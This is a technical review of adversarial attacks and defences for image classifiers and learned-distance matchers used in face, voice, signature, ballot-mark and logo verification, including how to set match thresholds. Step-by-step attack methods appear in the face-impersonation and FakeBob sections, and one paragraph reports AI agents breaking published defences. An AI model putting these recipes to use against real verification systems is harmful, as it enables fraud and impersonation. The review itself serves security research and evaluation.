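The adversarially trained Max-Mahalanobis network's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 43.48%. That is slightly below the score for plain adversarial training, but the two networks had different architectures, so the difference doesn't show that the new loss did harm. In Pang and colleagues' own comparison, adding the new loss to adversarial training had gained only about one point. Their test missed adversarial examples that lowered accuracy by a further 11.5 points, so it can't establish an advantage that small.

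Triplet loss adversarial training held up much better, with accuracy dropping from 50.03% to 47.41%. Its advantage over plain adversarial training was 4.8 points in Mao and colleagues' tests and 3.4 points under AutoAttack. Some of the original gain came from making cross-entropy attacks less effective. Switching from APGD-CE to APGD-DLR lowered the triplet network's accuracy by 2.2 points, compared with 0.5 points for the network with plain adversarial training. But roughly two thirds of the gain remained after four different attacks, which is good evidence that it is real.

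### Logit pairing with more attack steps

Adversarial logit pairing failed a simpler test. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) started with the evaluation program that Kannan and colleagues had published. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 was enough to lower accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps.

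Under a targeted attack with a budget of 16/255 on ImageNet, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly, compared with the 27.9% that Kannan and colleagues had reported. The attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. When any wrong label would do, accuracy fell to 0.1%. An undefended network also scored close to zero at this budget, so pairing slowed the attack but did not make it less successful. Plots of the loss around individual images showed that pairing had made the surface bumpier and sometimes lowered it close to the image, so PGD needed more steps to reach a higher loss.

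Engstrom and colleagues attacked only the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Kannan and colleagues told them that the published figures came from other, unreleased networks. The released network was also trained on clean images with the pairing term, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training.

Mosbach and colleagues tested that combination by training their own networks. Pairing random clean images and squeezing logits both gave almost no protection. Accuracy was 4.1% on MNIST and 0.0% on CIFAR-10 with clean pairing, and 5.0% and 1.7% with logit squeezing. Adversarial pairing did better. The table shows robust accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. The attack budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and on Tiny ImageNet the attacker had to make the network output a particular wrong label.

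| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half clean, half attacked images | 88.2% | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| The same, with pairing | 89.9% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| Attacked images only | 88.0% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| The same, with pairing | 85.7% | 6.4% | 16.5% |

Pairing added between 1.7 and 4.1 points of accuracy when half the training images were clean and half were attacked. When all of them were attacked, as in Mądry and colleagues' method, pairing made no real difference on two datasets and appeared to lower accuracy on the third. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so a difference of a point or two could be chance. The most likely explanation is that pairing made up for some of the attacked images that mixed training left out. Mosbach and colleagues also caution that the gain in mixed training may not be real robustness, because pairing still distorted the loss surface.

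### Independent attacks on detectors

AutoAttack only tries to change the label, so each detector needs its own attack. Some detectors and classifiers count nearest neighbours. A count such as "seven of the ten neighbours are 8s" changes only when one neighbour replaces another, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient attacks can't use it directly. But an attacker can replace the count with a smooth approximation that rises as the image's embedding approaches examples of the wrong class. Sitawarin and Wagner did this in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019). They attacked a method that, much like Deep Latent Defence, compares an image with its nearest training images at several layers of a network. *AdvKnn* (2019) uses a small differentiable component to estimate which neighbours an image will have, so that attackers can use existing gradient attacks. *Minimum-Norm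 Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) looks for the smallest change that makes the attack succeed. Nearest-neighbour counting therefore masks gradients, perhaps unintentionally, without removing adversarial examples.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes an attack that reverses the usual aim, making large, visible changes to an image while the model keeps its original, correct label. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network still labelled all of the most heavily altered images correctly, while a second network recognised only 48.5% of them. Detectors based on the model's confidence caught none of these images. A detector that measures how far an image's embedding lies from typical ones caught every one, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. But when the attack also targeted this detector, it evaded detection and was just as successful as before. The attack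 allowed much larger changes than usual perturbation budgets do, so this result doesn't show that the same detector would fail against small perturbations.

Query monitors, which look for a series of near-identical images from one account, have had a similar history. Chen and colleagues weakened their own monitor by disguising the queries. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng and colleagues later tested monitors of this type against attackers who adapt to them and reached the conclusion stated in the title.

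### How much of the surviving gain is adversarial training?

In these CIFAR-10 retests, comparison-based losses kept substantial robust accuracy only when the model was trained on attacked images. Models that relied on separation alone ended up with robust accuracy at or near zero. The contrastive pretraining methods that held up under AutoAttack at this budget had also all trained on attacked images.

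Training on attacked images doesn't guarantee that reported gains will hold, though. Feature scattering creates its training attacks without labels, by moving the embeddings of a whole batch. The original paper reported 60.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but AutoAttack measured 36.64%, well below plain adversarial training. APGD-CE, which uses cross-entropy loss, still left accuracy at 64.42%, so the main weakness of the original test was again the attack's loss.

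It is harder to say whether adversarial training explains *all* of the gain from triplets. Mao and colleagues compared networks of the same architecture, so the 3.4 points that remained under AutoAttack are probably due to the triplet loss. But changes to adversarial training that don't involve comparing examples have had effects at least as large. In Croce and Hein's results, another adversarially trained network, from a public software library, scored 49.25% without a triplet loss. A third, from a study of overfitting in adversarial training, scored 53.42%, although it was twice as wide as Mao and colleagues' network.

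RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by robust accuracy, allows a closer comparison for one other method, hypersphere embedding. This method gives embeddings and class directions a fixed length, so the classifier compares only their angles, as cosine similarity does. Combined with adversarial training, it scored 53.74%. With the same architecture, the network from the overfitting study scored 53.42%, and one from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* scored 54.39% through careful choice of ordinary training settings.

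The simplest use of comparison may be the most successful. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, penalises the difference between a network's output for a clean image and its output for an attacked copy. This resembles logit pairing but compares probabilities instead of logits. With the same architecture, TRADES scored 53.08%, the triplet loss 47.41% and plain adversarial training 44.04%. The training recipes also differed in other ways, so the nine-point lead over plain adversarial training can't all be attributed to the pairing term. Still, matching an image with its own attacked copy has a better record than pushing different classes apart.

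### The current leaders

The top network on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10, which ranks 98 defended networks at a budget of 8/255, has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. It comes from a 2024 paper on how robustness grows with network size and the amount of training data, and it was trained on 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it in first place. Each of the top ten entries either was trained on at least 20 million synthetic images or builds on a network that was.

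None of their titles mentions a triplet, contrastive or prototype loss. The closest is the ninth entry, *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, at 67.73%. It modifies a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, which TRADES applies to clean and attacked images. The triplet loss is 77th, the Max-Mahalanobis loss with adversarial training is 81st, and the prototype conformity loss is 96th. ClusTR, which trains a network to cluster its embeddings by class, is last of the defended networks with 0.00%.

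These rankings compare whole systems, and nobody seems to have trained one with a triplet loss on 300 million extra images. Mao and colleagues' low position therefore mostly reflects the method's age. But the leaderboard does show that the large improvements since 2019 came from more data and bigger networks, which added over 25 points, many times what the triplet loss added.

Robust networks are still considerably less accurate on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared nearly all of the CIFAR-10 networks on this list with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust ones were 7.6 points less accurate on clean images. The ten most robust averaged 93.65%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network of any design.

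### Attacks that AutoAttack misses

AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so it isn't an adaptive attack, and Croce and Hein present it only as a minimum test. MeanSparse, the second entry on the CIFAR-10 list, shows why. It gives a finished network an extra operation that removes small variations in the network's internal values. This raised the leading network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. When testers adapted the attack by replacing the operation's gradient with a smoother approximation, accuracy fell to 73.10%, which erased the whole gain.

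On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, MeanSparse likewise raised the leading network's score from 42.67% to 44.78%, and the adapted attack cut it to 42.25%.

Even a transferred attack can succeed where AutoAttack fails. One CIFAR-10 defence added a new block to an existing robust network and scored 71.28% against AutoAttack. When testers also tried attacks transferred from the original network, its accuracy fell to 64.20%. The new block had evidently masked gradients that attackers could still get from the original network.

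Some researchers have tried to automate the search for better attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) describes a program that builds a set of attacks by repeatedly adding the one that fools the most additional images per step. The resulting sets matched or outperformed existing ones, including AutoAttack, on 44 of the 45 leading defences tested, and found the lowest robust accuracy then known for 29 of the 45. *Auto-ART* (2026) checks a network for signs of gradient masking before the main attacks begin. One sign is a large gap between the results of attacks with and without access to the network. Checking for this gap would have exposed the Max-Mahalanobis loss.

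AI agents can now write adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective. Its benchmark includes 51 working implementations of defences from research papers, and agents read each paper and its code, then try to produce adversarial examples. In the paper's final version, the best combination of agents broke 37% of these defences and 87% of a separate set simplified for teaching. A single agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences, and one running Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so today's agents would probably break many more. Designers of a new learned distance or detector can therefore have an agent attack it before they publish.

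## Is a network that compares pairs harder to fool than a classifier?

A network that compares pairs is probably no harder to fool than a classifier if neither has had adversarial training. Attacks on undefended verifiers for ballot marks, signatures, faces and logos have done about as much damage as attacks on undefended classifiers. The difficulty also depends on the attacker's goal, since avoiding a match is usually easy, while causing a false match is harder but still feasible.

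### Why a false match might be hard to cause

An ordinary classifier gives every image some label, so an embedding that leaves the region for its own class always lands in the region for another. A matcher accepts only embeddings near one particular reference. If embeddings are 128-dimensional unit vectors and the system accepts a cosine similarity of 0.4 or more, an embedding that pointed in a random direction would pass about once in 750,000 tries. Real embeddings aren't spread this evenly, but an impostor at a border gate does have to resemble one specific passport holder.

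A matcher also lacks the list of class probabilities that many attacks use. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* points out that such attacks don't carry over directly to face verification, where there is no fixed set of identities. This is a small obstacle, because the attacker can use the distance instead.

A system can make false matches harder still by requiring the query to match several references. Suppose two photographs of one person have embeddings 0.4 apart and the match threshold is 0.5. If the query must match both, the accepted region shrinks to the overlap between two spheres. But a point halfway between the references is only 0.2 from each, so an impostor whose embedding reaches that point still passes. The stricter rule also makes a missed match easier to cause, because the attacker only has to move the query's embedding out of one sphere. Accepting a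 match with any one reference makes false matches easier to cause and missed matches harder.

Another argument for comparison is that a matcher can handle new classes without retraining. *Phishpedia* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that finds the logo on a web page and compares it with the logos of 181 well-known brands. If the logo matches a brand but the web address belongs to somebody else, the system reports the page as phishing. In one test, the researchers trained the matcher on 130 brands and added the other 51 afterwards. It recognised 87.5% of 7,411 phishing pages that imitated the new brands, about the same as its overall rate.

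When criminals start imitating a new brand, a defender can respond quickly by adding its logo and keeping the same encoder. This doesn't make the matcher harder to fool, though, because a weakness in the encoder can affect every new logo too.

### Why a distance is convenient to attack

The gradient of a learned distance is easy to calculate. For a query x and a reference x₁, Panum and colleagues write it as

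∇ₓD = [ (f(x) − f(x₁)) / D ]ᵀ · ∇ₓf(x).

The part in square brackets always has length one, so the gradient doesn't fade just because the two embeddings are very close or very far apart. An attack on a matcher's distance is therefore not hindered by the vanishing gradients that helped some weak classifiers pass PGD tests.

This difference is smaller than it seems, because AutoAttack already gets around the problem in classifiers. The smooth distance removes one way a matcher can look robust by accident, but it doesn't show that the matcher is weaker.

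The geometry of the embedding space makes avoiding a match easier than causing a false one, since nearly every direction leads away from a match. Face recognition researchers call the first attack dodging and the second impersonation. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) explains that a dodging attack can also stop the system from detecting a face at all, in which case the system never uses the learned distance.

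Defences are also harder to apply to a matcher than to a classifier. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give an attacked image of a dog the label "dog", which stays fixed throughout training. A matcher's target is instead an embedding, which moves as the encoder changes. Ke warns that this movement can keep training from stabilising when researchers adapt classifier defences such as TRADES.

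### Attacks on ballot-mark and signature verifiers

The ballot-mark network that Zhao and colleagues attacked, MarkMatch, helps to detect ballot stuffing, in which one person fills in many ballots. They also attacked three signature verifiers, with these results:

| Verifier | Images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarkMatch | Ballot marks | 95.4% | 38.6% |
| SigNet | Signatures | 100.0% | 50.0% |
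| SigScatNet | Signatures | 98.2% | 32.4% |
| DenseNet verifier | Signatures | 97.0% | 50.1% |

The attack altered both images in each pair, within limits of 16/255 per pixel value and an L2 norm of 2.5. A change of that norm, spread evenly over a 51 × 51 pixel ballot image, is about 7/255 per value, slightly less than the 8/255 used in many classifier tests. Removing the L2 limit lowered MarkMatch's accuracy only from 38.6% to 37.8%.

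The attacker had large advantages. Zhao and colleagues had full access to MarkMatch and trained the generator on 1,578 pairs from the network's test set, then tested the attack on the remaining 394. A real attacker might have neither the model nor so many images from the same source.

In another respect, the test made the attack harder than it needed to be. The generator altered each image separately, without seeing the other image or being told whether the pair matched. A real attacker usually knows which error they want, so an attack aimed only at that error could well do more damage.

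None of the verifiers had adversarial training. Zhao and colleagues tried only one defence, transforming the images at random before comparing them. This raised MarkMatch's accuracy under attack from 36.3% to 48.0% and lowered its clean accuracy from 95.4% to 93.9%. The undefended score in this test differed slightly from the one in the main test. An attacker who expects random transformations can prepare a change that works across many of them, as attacks on physical objects already do to cope with rotation and changing light. Accuracy against such an attacker may therefore be lower than 48.0%.

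Zhao and colleagues conclude that contrastive systems have fundamentally different vulnerabilities from classifiers. Their experiments can't establish this, because they didn't attack a classifier.

### How accuracy hides the type of error

Zhao and colleagues report accuracy but not separate rates for false and missed matches. When a test has equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs,

accuracy = 1 − (false match rate + missed match rate)/2.

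At 50% accuracy, the rates of missed matches and false matches add up to 100%. The system may reject every pair, or it may accept every pair. A bank using it to check signatures would stop every forger but turn away all its customers in the first case, and would pay every forger in the second.

MarkMatch's lower score does show that the network made both kinds of error. An accuracy of 38.6% means it judged 152 of the 394 pairs correctly and 242 incorrectly. The test set was approximately balanced, so about 197 pairs matched. Even if the network missed all of these, the other 45 or so errors must have been false matches, about 22.8% of the non-matching pairs. By the same reasoning, it must have missed at least about 22.8% of the matching pairs.

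The similarity scores suggest that missed matches were more common than false ones. MarkMatch accepts pairs with a cosine similarity above about 0.39. After the attack, the average was −0.17 for matching pairs and 0.23 for non-matching pairs, both below the threshold. The false matches came from non-matching pairs that scored well above their average.

In a check for ballot stuffing, a missed match lets the culprit escape, while a false match casts suspicion on innocent voters. The attack was therefore probably best at causing missed matches, the error a ballot stuffer would want.

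If the signature tests also had equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, SigScatNet's 32.4% accuracy would mean a false match rate of at least 35.2%. However, Zhao and colleagues report an equal split only for the ballot marks.

These scores are also hard to compare with a classifier's accuracy under attack, because a verifier that rejects every pair in a balanced test still scores 50%. SigNet's 50.0% could therefore be as complete a failure as a classifier's 0%.

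### Impersonating someone in a face-recognition system

*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can often impersonate someone to a matcher without a picture of that person or access to the system's weights. The attacker needs only the similarity scores that the system returns for 100 submitted faces. Impersonation should be the attack that a matcher resists best, because the attacker has to reach one specific person's embedding.

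The method works like finding a location from several measurements:

1. The attacker takes a publicly available face-recognition model and picks 100 faces whose embeddings are almost perpendicular to each other. These faces cover the main ways in which people's embeddings differ.
2. The attacker submits each face and records how similar the system rates it to the enrolled person.
3. The attacker uses the scores to estimate where the enrolled person would lie in the public model's embedding space.
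4. A second network turns this estimated embedding into a picture of a face, which the attacker submits.

In a space with only two dimensions, scores of 0.6 and 0.8 against two perpendicular faces would place the enrolled person at (0.6, 0.8). Real embeddings have more dimensions than the attacker has scores, so the estimate is incomplete, but 100 well-chosen directions can make it accurate enough to pass as the enrolled person. When Kim and colleagues removed the other sources of error, more than 97% of estimates passed at a threshold that strangers pass once in a million attempts.

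The attack relies on separately trained face models arranging people in nearly the same way. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of face photographs, it fooled Amazon's Rekognition service 92.8% of the time at a confidence threshold of 99, the level Amazon recommends for law enforcement. An earlier attack of this kind succeeded 0.33% of the time when Kim and colleagues repeated it. Against three open models with a false match rate of one in a million, the new attack succeeded 33% to 89% of the time.

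This is strong evidence that a small accepted region doesn't guarantee security. A random face will almost never land in the region, but an attacker can learn something about where it is from each score. The 100 faces are also deliberately unlike each other, so a monitor that flags near-identical queries would probably miss them.

The result doesn't show how well the system resists small perturbations, because the attack creates a new face. The generated faces don't look like the people they impersonate, so a guard might notice. Kim and colleagues submitted the images digitally and didn't test whether the attack works with printed images or gets past a check for a live person.

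Hiding the scores would stop this version of the attack, though Kim and colleagues note that insiders might still see them. An attacker can also work without scores. In *Efficient Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) attacked face models using only the models' final decisions.

Another defence is to rearrange the embeddings so that an attacker can learn little about their arrangement from a public model. One model of this kind reduced the success rate of the 100-query attack to 0.13%. With a loss that spreads embeddings more evenly, the attack still succeeded 41.3% of the time.

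Adversarial training may also help. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), most adversarially trained face models resisted an attack that built impostor faces from similarity scores, but one did not. The paper suggests that the outcome depended on whether the attacker could use the scores. Some of the resistance may therefore come from less informative scores rather than a more stable distance.

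Physical attacks must work from different angles and under different lighting. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* describes two attacks, GenAP and Face3DAdv, that use an image generator to design patches for the face. Face3DAdv also accounts for changes in the three-dimensional view. An attacker who can tamper with a model's training may not need to target one person. The face-verification survey describes "master-key" patterns that make a tampered network accept an impostor as the genuine user.

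### Logo matchers and a partial comparison with classifiers

Unlike an impostor, a phishing site needs to avoid a match while using a logo that people still recognise. Lin and colleagues attacked Phishpedia's Siamese network on 1,000 logos, which it normally matched with 93.5% accuracy. Three gradient attacks reduced this to between 0.0% and 0.1%, while JSMA, which changes only a few pixels, left it at 80.9%. Phishpedia compares each logo with several versions of the brand's logo and needs to match only one, but the extra references did not protect it from the gradient attacks.

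Lin and colleagues then replaced a smooth function inside the network with a staircase, whose gradient is zero except at the jumps. Accuracy returned to 93.5% under all four attacks. This is a clear case of gradient masking, as they acknowledge. When they attacked the network with estimated gradients, accuracy fell to 64.6% if three layers had the staircase, but only to 92.6% if all 17 did. They explain that errors in the estimates build up across layers. Those errors make the attack less effective, but adversarial examples may still exist.

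*Attacking logo-based phishing website detectors with adversarial perturbations* (Lee, Xin and colleagues, 2023) compared a Siamese logo matcher that used a convolutional network with two classifiers that used different types of transformer, ViT and Swin. On clean images, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the matcher recognised about 6 percentage points more of the protected logos than ViT and about 12 more than Swin.

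For each model, Lee and colleagues trained a generator to alter logos so that the model no longer recognised them. The table shows how much training the generator needed before the model failed to recognise 90% of the altered logos.

| Target | Passes through the training logos | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Siamese matcher | 1 | 8 minutes |
| Swin classifier | 12 | 277 minutes |
| ViT classifier | 62 | 744 minutes |

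The Siamese matcher was by far the quickest to defeat when the attacker could train against it. It did better against transferred attacks. Logos from the generator trained on ViT fooled the matcher about 42% of the time, the lowest rate among the models tested; the highest was 95%. Adding Phishpedia's staircase function barely changed the matcher's rate. But ViT was the hardest to fool on average across all three generators.

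Neither approach therefore wins overall, and the comparison is hard to interpret because the encoders differ. Lee and colleagues had also trained the matcher's encoder as a logo classifier before using it to compare embeddings. The gap between 8 and 744 minutes may be due more to the type of network than to whether it compares or classifies.

Lee and colleagues tried adversarial training only on ViT, the classifier that was hardest to fool on average. Replacing between 30% and 70% of the training logos with attacked ones reduced the original generator's success rate from over 80% to under 20%. When the attacker trained a new generator against each defended network, the rate rose to between 60% and 90%, and was lowest for the network trained on the most attacked logos. The same training might have helped the matcher more than it helped ViT, or less.

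The altered logos also looked convincing to people. When 30 students rated pairs of original and altered logos for similarity on a five-point scale, 66% of the ratings were 4 or 5. Real phishing attacks often don't require such elaborate changes. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) found that simple visible changes to logos also weaken these detectors considerably.

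### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies compares a Siamese matcher with a classifier under attack using the same encoder and perturbation budget. The closest evidence comes from Mao and colleagues' work on triplet loss adversarial training. Under attack, their CIFAR-10 encoder reached 51.6% accuracy when images were labelled by its final layer and 51.7% when they were labelled by their nearest neighbours in its embedding space. The scores are nearly identical, but the nearest-neighbour method had an easier test if the attack targeted only the final layer.

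Training by comparison gives no clear advantage, since Gupta and colleagues found that contrastive networks trained without labels were easier to attack on CIFAR-10 than supervised ones.

There is also some evidence that matchers and classifiers share weaknesses. In *Siamese networks for generating adversarial examples*, Kulkarni and Abubakar used a CIFAR-10 classifier to label 5,000 pictures of food. They trained a Siamese network to predict whether two pictures had received the same label, then searched for a perturbation that would reverse its decisions. Adding one such perturbation to the CIFAR-10 test images changed the classifier's label about 43% of the time, more often than random noise did. However, the perturbation was large, at about 25/255 per pixel value, and some overlap was to be expected because the Siamese network had learned from the classifier's own labels.

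A fair test would attach both a classifier and a match threshold to the same encoder. It would compare dodging with attacks that accept any wrong label, and impersonation with attacks that need one particular label. It would also give both attackers the same access and let them change only the query, because a classifier has no second image to alter. Without these controls, a matcher can look stronger just because its attacker had a harder goal, or weaker because its attacker could change both images.

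## Where to set the match threshold when inputs may be attacked

The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how often attacks happen, but no threshold will protect the network if an attacker can change the learned distance by a large amount. The usual methods for choosing a threshold don't account for attacks because they use only unaltered pairs.

### Choosing a threshold from honest pairs

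The designer computes the distance for each pair in a labelled set held out from training, then plots the missed match rate and the false match rate over a range of thresholds. As the threshold rises, missed matches become rarer and false matches more common, so the two curves cross.

Take an invented system whose distances follow normal distributions (bell curves). Matching pairs have a mean distance of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15, while non-matching pairs have a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. At a threshold of 1.0, halfway between the means, the system misses 0.4% of matching pairs and accepts 2.3% of non-matching ones. The designer could instead pick a point on the curves in one of four ways:

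- Take the equal error point, where the two rates are the same. Here that is a threshold of 0.943, with both rates at 1.1%.
- Maximise Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates. The best threshold is 0.954, with 0.9% missed matches and 1.3% false ones.
- Fix the false match rate and accept whatever missed match rate follows. A limit of 1 in 10,000 needs a threshold of 0.656, and the system then misses 35% of matching pairs.
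- Minimise the expected cost per attempt, (1 − q)·c₁·(missed match rate) + q·c₂·(false match rate), where q is the share of attempts that come from impostors and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of a missed match and a false match. If q is 1% and a false match costs 1,000 times as much as a missed one, the best threshold is 0.865, with 3.9% missed matches and 0.4% false ones.

Youden's J is a special case of the fourth method. It minimises expected cost only if (1 − q)·c₁ equals q·c₂, for example when one attempt in 100 comes from an impostor and a false match costs 99 times as much as a missed match. A designer who uses J assumes this equality, perhaps without noticing. The equal error point doesn't use costs, although *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022) gives it as the way to set the threshold of a voice recognition system.

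Fitting curves to the distances can give error rates so low that no test could include enough samples to confirm them. *Unclonable anti-counterfeiting labels based on microlens arrays and luminescent microparticles* (2021) fitted normal curves to the scores of matching and non-matching label images, set the threshold where the error curves crossed, and estimated the probability of either error at around 10⁻¹⁵. That estimate depends on the normal curves holding far beyond the observed scores. It also describes accidental matches between genuine labels, so it doesn't show how often a forger would succeed.

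### The training margin is a different number

The margin in a contrastive or triplet loss is easy to confuse with the match threshold. The margin shapes the encoder during training, so changing it requires retraining. The threshold sets how close two inputs must be to count as a match, and the owner can change it at any time.

A contrastive loss with a margin of 1 stops pushing non-matching pairs apart once they are 1 apart, but the best threshold could still be 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the distances the trained network produces. The triplet margin is a gap between two distances rather than a distance between two inputs, and a triplet loss can be zero when no single threshold works. With a margin of 0.2, one anchor could have its matching image at a squared distance of 0.3 and its non-matching image at 0.5, while another has them at 0.9 and 1.1. Both triplets have zero loss, but a threshold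 high enough to accept the second anchor's match at 0.9 also accepts the first anchor's non-match at 0.5.

Published thresholds can also be hard to interpret because many systems don't use a distance. Zhao and colleagues used Youden's J on validation pairs to choose a threshold of about 0.9962 for MarkMatch, the ballot-mark network. MarkMatch divides the cosine similarity by 0.07 and then applies a sigmoid to get a score between 0 and 1, so a cosine of 0 becomes 0.5 and a cosine of 0.2 becomes about 0.95. The threshold therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.39, not to 99.62% certainty. Between embeddings of length one, that is a distance of about 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

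### Operating points for face recognition

Designers of face-recognition systems usually fix the false match rate. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, Grother (2026) says the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy. The owner decides how often a stranger may pass, and the algorithm's quality then determines how many genuine users are rejected.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover logging in to US government services, require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower. The earlier limit was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. The guidelines also recommend a missed match rate below 5%. At the required false match rate, the invented system's missed match rate would be seven times that. NIST explains that designers usually favour a low false match rate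 because a genuine user who fails can try again or log in another way.

The best face algorithms easily meet both limits. NIST's comparison of algorithms uses a default false match rate of 1 in a million, the same rate Apple claims for Face ID. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that an algorithm ranked 112th out of more than 350 missed 1.08% of matching border photographs at this false match rate.

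These rates are averages, and the same threshold can be much looser for some people than for others. Grother shows that one 2023 algorithm, at a threshold with a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000, had a rate of about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. NIST's guidelines require one fixed threshold to meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group, so the threshold has to be set for the group with the highest false match rate. Otherwise an impostor in that group could find a victim they resemble without altering anything.

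All of these limits apply to what NIST calls zero-effort impostors, who present their own face. For people who use a mask, a printed photograph or something similar, the guidelines recommend an acceptance rate below 7%, which is 700 times the limit for zero-effort impostors.

### What an attack does to the two error rates

Suppose an attacker can change every distance in the invented system by 0.3. Pushing matching pairs apart raises their mean distance from 0.6 to 0.9, and pulling non-matching pairs together lowers their mean distance from 1.4 to 1.1. The table shows the error rates before and after the attack.

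| How the designer chose the threshold | Threshold | Missed, honest | False, honest | Missed, attacked | False, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the means | 1.0 | 0.4% | 2.3% | 25% | 31% |
| Youden's J | 0.954 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 36% | 23% |
| Equal error point | 0.943 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 39% | 22% |
| Lowest expected cost | 0.865 | 3.9% | 0.4% | 59% | 12% |
| To keep attacked false matches at 2.3% | 0.7 | 25% | 0.02% | 91% | 2.3% |
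| False match rate of 1 in 10,000 | 0.656 | 35% | 0.01% | 95% | 1.3% |

At a threshold of 1.0, the attack raises missed matches from 0.4% to 25% and false matches from 2.3% to 31%. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 brings false matches under attack back to 2.3%, but the system then rejects a quarter of honest users, and an attacker who wants to avoid a match succeeds 91% of the time. No threshold keeps both error rates below 28% under attack, because the distances for matching and non-matching pairs then overlap too much.

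Moving the threshold therefore only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Reducing both requires training that shrinks the shift an attack causes. If adversarial training halved that shift to 0.15, a threshold of 1.0 would give 4.8% missed matches and 11% false ones under attack, with no change for honest users. In practice, such training usually also worsens results on clean inputs. In Zhou and Patel's tests on birds, robust training lowered recall on clean images by 19 points, which suggests that it also brought clean images of different classes closer together. The designer has to choose the threshold again after any such training because the distances change.

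A uniform shift is also a simplification, and the best response depends on the attack. One gradient attack on MarkMatch lowered the average cosine similarity of matching pairs to 0.36, just under the threshold of 0.39, while non-matching pairs averaged 0.09. A threshold nearer 0.2 might have recovered many of those matches. After Zhao and colleagues' stronger attack, non-matching pairs scored higher on average than matching ones, so no threshold was sensible. Tuning the threshold to one known attack is therefore a weak defence, because the attacker can use a different attack.

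### Attackers who aim for the threshold

A stricter threshold helps only if attackers can't adjust to it, and they often can when the system returns scores. *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen et al., 2019) describes FakeBob, an attack that makes small changes to a recording of one person's voice until a speaker-recognition system accepts it as somebody else's. The system gives closer matches higher scores and accepts any voice that scores at or above its threshold. The attacker sees the scores and decisions but not the threshold.

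FakeBob first estimates the threshold:

1. The attacker submits a voice that the system rejects, and notes its score.
2. The attacker sets a target higher than that score by a tenth of its size.
3. The attacker alters the voice, using the scores to estimate which changes help, until it reaches the target or the system accepts it.
4. If the system still rejects the voice, the attacker raises the target by the same amount and continues.

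The attacker uses the score of the first accepted voice as an estimate of the threshold, so the estimate can't be below the real value. For one system, Chen and colleagues tried five thresholds from 1.45 to 1.84. The estimates ran from 1.47 to 1.87, and none was more than 0.03 too high. Estimating the lowest threshold took about ten and a half minutes and the highest about thirteen, so the stricter setting delayed the attacker by less than three minutes.

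Without an attack, two of the speaker-verification systems rejected 1.0% and 5.0% of genuine speakers and accepted 11.0% and 10.4% of impostors. FakeBob succeeded about 99% of the time against both, changing the audio by at most 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. Both systems were statistical models, but a third that used a neural network gave similar results. The thresholds were very loose by the standards of face recognition. Chen and colleagues found that results varied little when the threshold was set at the equal error point, but the attack might well take longer against a system that accepts only one stranger in 10,000.

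Newer work still tests voices at the equal error point. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) repeats FakeBob against five speaker-verification systems, with 50 attempts on each. Its query counts leave out any queries needed to find the threshold. This makes attack methods easier to compare but understates how many queries an attack on an unfamiliar system would need.

A strict threshold does much better against an attacker who gets no feedback. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) made synthetic fingerprints designed to match as many people as possible. They trained a neural network to turn 100 numbers into a realistic partial fingerprint. An evolutionary search then adjusted those numbers for three days, keeping the prints that a commercial matcher, VeriFinger, wrongly matched to the most people. They tested the resulting prints against those of 360 people whose fingerprints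 were not used in the search.

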